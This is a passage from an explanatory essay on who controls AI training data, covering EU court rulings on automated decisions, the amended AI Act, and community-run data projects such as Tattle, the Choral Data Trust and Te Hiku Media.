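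Regulators can sometimes get the model deleted as well as the data. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum agreed with the US Federal Trade Commission to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. The case depended on the company having deceived users about face recognition and about deleting their photos. Someone whose picture a developer openly copies from a public website can't make the same argument.

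### European rights over automated decisions

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organization can still make such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorizes them or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

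In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice largely closed an apparent loophole in the word "solely", in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A credit agency could say that it only calculates a score, while the bank could say that its staff make the decision. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the agency wouldn't have to explain the score and the bank wouldn't be able to.

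Staff who simply approve what a computer recommends don't count as human intervention. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber had used automated decisions to dismiss several drivers, and that the human involvement Uber described was little more than symbolic. The drivers had a union's support. When Uber didn't fully comply with an order to explain the decisions, a lower court made it pay €584,000.

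The EU court's second major ruling, in February 2025, settled how much an organization has to explain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the agency must describe, in terms the customer can understand, which personal data it used and how. Saying how different data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over a complicated formula isn't. If the agency wants to protect a trade secret, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides what the customer may see.

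A household in district A of the invented welfare office would learn from such an explanation that its risk score is 1.5% and would be 0.5% in district B. That would be accurate and useful for a complaint, but the household wouldn't learn that the office had labeled 9,000 unchecked households as honest. The household also has a right to correct its own file, but the score comes from the records of all 5,000 households in the district, so the file may contain no mistake. The GDPR gives people much stronger rights over their own records than over the dataset.

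The rulings may have had effects beyond individual cases. In 2025 SCHUFA announced a simpler score, based on 12 criteria, that people would be able to calculate themselves. The company had other reasons to improve its reputation, so the rulings may not fully explain the change.

### The AI Act after its amendment

The EU's AI Act regulates datasets directly. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to keep track of where their data came from, how people labeled them and what assumptions were made, and to look for gaps and bias. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as error-free and complete for their purpose as possible. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring and software that sorts job applications among the high-risk uses. Rotterdam's training data, which had far too few records of young people, would have been hard to defend under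 this rule.

However, Article 10 doesn't apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards they were supposed to write, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The amendment left the duties on general-purpose models in place, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

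| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 on automated decisions | Applies |
| Ban on scraping faces indiscriminately to build recognition databases | Applies since February 2025 |
| Public summary of the content used to train general-purpose models | Applies since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Data quality in uses such as hiring and credit scoring | Starts in December 2027 |
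| Data quality for AI in regulated products | Starts in August 2028 |
| GDPR changes to make AI training easier | Under negotiation |

The public summary is the main way outsiders are entitled to learn what is in a chatbot's training data. The Commission's template asks developers to describe their main sources and list the top tenth of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies. A large newspaper can probably learn from this whether a developer used its articles, but a photographer's small website may not be listed. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary.

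The amendment also allows developers and users of AI to process sensitive data, such as records of ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data wouldn't work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. This removes an obstacle to measuring bias. But the regulation states that it creates no obligation to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk group, so organizations using those systems can choose not to check.

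The GDPR may soon change. Member states agreed on a common position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), companies could train AI on personal data without consent if this served their "legitimate interest", while people would keep a right to object. Parliament is expected to settle its position in February and then negotiate with the member states. The original proposal would also have changed Article 22, but an early Council draft dropped that part, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

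Companies already rely on legitimate interest. In May 2025, Meta began training on the public posts of European adults who had not filled in an objection form, and a court in Cologne refused to stop it. *AI* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, argues that the new text would go much further, because the law would assume that a company's interest outweighs the person's. It would also cover people who have never used the company's products, including posts they wrote decades ago. These people could object only if they knew which company had their data.

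### Holding data together

One person's objection has little effect on a system that can learn about them from people who resemble them. Some groups therefore try to control data collectively, and have gone further than any individual right would allow.

Tattle, an organization in India, builds datasets that help software recognize online abuse. For *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026), Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor followed its work from April to December 2024 and interviewed 12 contributors and staff. One dataset lists more than 650 slurs in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English. Eight to ten people from feminist media organizations met online each week to add entries and record how severe each slur is, whether people use it casually and what makes it harmful.

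For the other dataset, 23 people, including social workers, journalists and psychologists, wrote Hindi prompts to test whether language models respond safely to hate and sex-related crimes. They worked in small groups over six 90-minute workshops, building on one another's ideas, and aimed to write 2,000 prompts. If everyone attended every workshop, they worked 207 hours in total and needed to write about ten prompts per person per hour to reach the target. By comparison, ImageNet's workers sorted 50 pictures a minute.

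Unlike the annotators in Sofia, Tattle's contributors had experience of the subject and helped decide what counted as harm. Their influence was limited because the industry consortium MLCommons paid for the prompts and had drawn up the 12 hazard categories that the two came from. Tattle also hadn't settled what a fair reward would be beyond a minimum or living wage, what rights contributors should keep, or whose views should guide later decisions about the datasets. The lead researcher helped Tattle work on these questions, so the study is partly an insider's account. It documents a different way to make datasets but doesn't compare the resulting software with software built on ordinary datasets.

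A data trust puts a steward in charge of data, with a duty to act for the people who contributed it. For a 2024 exhibition at London's Serpentine gallery, the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst made recordings with 15 British choirs. The gallery's Choral Data Trust appointed a data steward and developed rules for the recordings with legal advisers. Outside partners then trained AI models on the recordings. The choirs knew about this specific purpose and consented to it, which almost nobody whose work is in a scraped dataset has done.

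### Indigenous data sovereignty

Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples have a right to govern data about their members, lands and cultures. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance summarized this claim in the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles respond to the open data movement, which focuses on whether people can find and reuse a dataset, not on who gains when they do.

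A dispute over blood samples shows why individual consent may not be enough. Around 1990, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood for research they understood to be about diabetes. Researchers also used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins, and the origins research conflicted with the tribe's own account of where it came from. In 2010 Arizona's universities paid 41 members $700,000 and returned the samples. Returning a data file would be less effective, because other copies may exist.

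Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand, is the best example in AI of a community controlling its own data. In 2018, about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of Māori speech for the station in ten days. The station trained its own speech recognition models on the recordings and keeps both the data and the models under a license that requires any use to benefit Māori. It turned down companies that wanted the recordings.

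Te Hiku couldn't keep others from building Māori speech tools. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech model it released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours labeled as Māori. The community kept collective control of the data it had collected itself, but nobody needed its permission to use other Māori audio.

### Data as a commons

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats data trusts, cooperatives and Indigenous data governance as versions of an older institution, the commons. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, because each gets the full benefit of adding an animal but bears only part of the damage. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied that Hardin had described a pasture with no rules, while many real shared pastures had rules and had lasted for centuries.

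Ostrom found eight features that lasting commons tend to share. They have clear boundaries, rules that fit local conditions, and a way for most users to help change those rules. They also have monitoring of use, penalties that start out mild, and cheap ways to settle disputes. The government recognizes the users' right to organize, and large commons have several layers of organization.

By these standards, web text is like Hardin's pasture, since anyone can take it and the people who wrote it have no shared way to set rules. The choral dataset has boundaries and a steward. Unlike grass, a dataset isn't used up when people copy it. But someone has to keep checking, documenting and hosting it while others benefit for free, and that labor can run out. Enforcement is also harder. Villagers can see an extra cow, but a choir may never find out that a company has trained on a copy of its recordings.

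### Consent to training without a say over the model

Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues (2026), in *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data*, distinguish three things a group of artists might control: where their files are stored, on what terms the files circulate, and what happens when a model learns from them. They find that artists have gained control of the first two and that several projects ask for consent to training. But control nearly always ends once the model exists. The choirs consented to training, yet they don't decide who may adapt the model, on what terms it circulates or what happens to it after the exhibition.

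The TRANSFER Data Trust, a cooperative that artists formed after their gallery closed in 2023, has some of the strongest rules. Each studio keeps its own archive, and members vote every quarter on who looks after the system and share a commission on sales each year. Members can withdraw their work from the archive, but not from a model already trained on it. The model's weights combine what it learned from many works, so a developer cannot simply delete one artist's share.

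Technology that keeps data private doesn't give people control of the model either. In federated learning, each device trains the model on its own data and sends a central server only the changes to the weights. Google's phone keyboard works this way, and Google owns the model that users' typing improves.

Perry and colleagues want groups to be able to set terms for the model too, including who may use, modify or withdraw it. Existing tools do only part of this. Fairly Trained certifies that a developer had licenses for its training data, but only after the model has been trained. Creative Commons' CC Signals lets authors ask that a model trained on their work be open to everyone, but developers can ignore the request.

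The gap supports the institutional view, because the power that remains lies with whoever holds the model. The gap isn't universal, though. Te Hiku controls its models because it trained them itself, which suggests that a group needs computers and engineers as well as rights. A group that lacks these could try to set conditions on the model by contract before handing over its recordings. The choirs would have been well placed to do this, since the artists needed them to sing.

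### When participation is token

In 1969 the planner Sherry Arnstein described citizen participation as a ladder with eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Consultation is near the middle, because officials who listen may still do what they had planned. Critics say most participation in AI stops at consultation. Crooks and colleagues write that citizens' juries and similar bodies give people a voice but don't yet give them any power to decide. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues cite warnings that organizations can weaken participation or use it for their own ends.

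A practical way to judge an arrangement is to ask what the participants could decide or change and what they couldn't.

| Arrangement | Within participants' reach | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam's Participation Council | Persuading the city to drop variables such as age | Whether the pilot went ahead |
| Tattle's Hindi prompts | The prompts, and one of the two hazards | The funder's list of hazards |
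| Choral Data Trust | Whether their singing could train AI | Who may adapt the finished model |
| TRANSFER Data Trust | Withdrawing work and choosing stewards | Undoing a model's training |
| Te Hiku Media | Access to its recordings and models | Training on other Māori audio |

The objection applies most strongly to Amsterdam's council, which asked the city to stop, but the city continued. It is weaker against Tattle, whose contributors wrote and labeled the records themselves. Defenders of participation can also reply that partial influence is worth having, because leaving out one variable changes whom a model flags, even if the people who asked for the change would have preferred no model. But an organization that offers only what the middle column describes shouldn't say that the people it consults govern the system.

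### Who can afford consent

If developers must pay for permission, the richest can pay most easily. In 2025 American judges accepted training on books as fair use in cases against Anthropic and Meta, as Lee and colleagues note, but how the companies had obtained their copies remained in dispute. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million works. Although the payment was for piracy, not permission, it gives an idea of the sums involved, which a university or a small company couldn't raise.

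Removing the consent requirement wouldn't obviously help small firms. Max Schrems of noyb argues that the proposed change to the GDPR would mainly benefit companies that already hold enormous amounts of Europeans' data. A new company would have the same legal freedom as Google or Meta but not their data. Noyb campaigns against the change and has an interest in making it look bad, but this argument doesn't depend on how noyb interprets the proposal's wording.

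There is also evidence that a small team can build a useful model without buying text or ignoring owners' refusals. In 2025 Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or that its owners have licensed for anyone to use. The models they trained on it, with seven billion weights, performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 model of the same size, which had a similar training budget. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result doesn't show that open text is enough for a leading model.

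### The cost of staying out

If members of a group refuse to be in a dataset, the whole group may get worse service from the models trained on it. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients from a minority, of whom 300 have a certain disease. If half of the ill patients refuse to share their records but only a fifth of the healthy ones do, the dataset contains 150 ill and 560 healthy patients. The disease rate appears to be 21% instead of 30%, so a model trained on the data will underestimate the risk for everyone in the group, including those who shared their records.

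In 2009, Michelle Kho and colleagues reviewed 17 studies in which patients were asked for permission to use their medical records. About two-thirds agreed. Those who agreed often differed from those who didn't in age, sex, income or health, but the direction of the difference varied between studies. Researchers therefore can't correct for refusals with a standard formula, though they can publish how many people refused and compare those who agreed with known totals for the population.

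The objection assumes that the group would benefit from the system. It is much weaker when the police want faces for a recognition system or a welfare office wants records to choose whom to investigate. In those cases, people may be better off if the model works badly on them, although errors can also lead the police to the wrong person.

People may also agree to share data under certain conditions. Patients who don't want an insurer to have their records may accept a hospital study that keeps the records in the hospital and lets them withdraw. Te Hiku's speakers refused outside companies and still got speech recognition in their own language. They could do so because they had a trusted radio station, thousands of volunteers and their own engineers. A smaller language community may have to choose between a company's terms and no tool.
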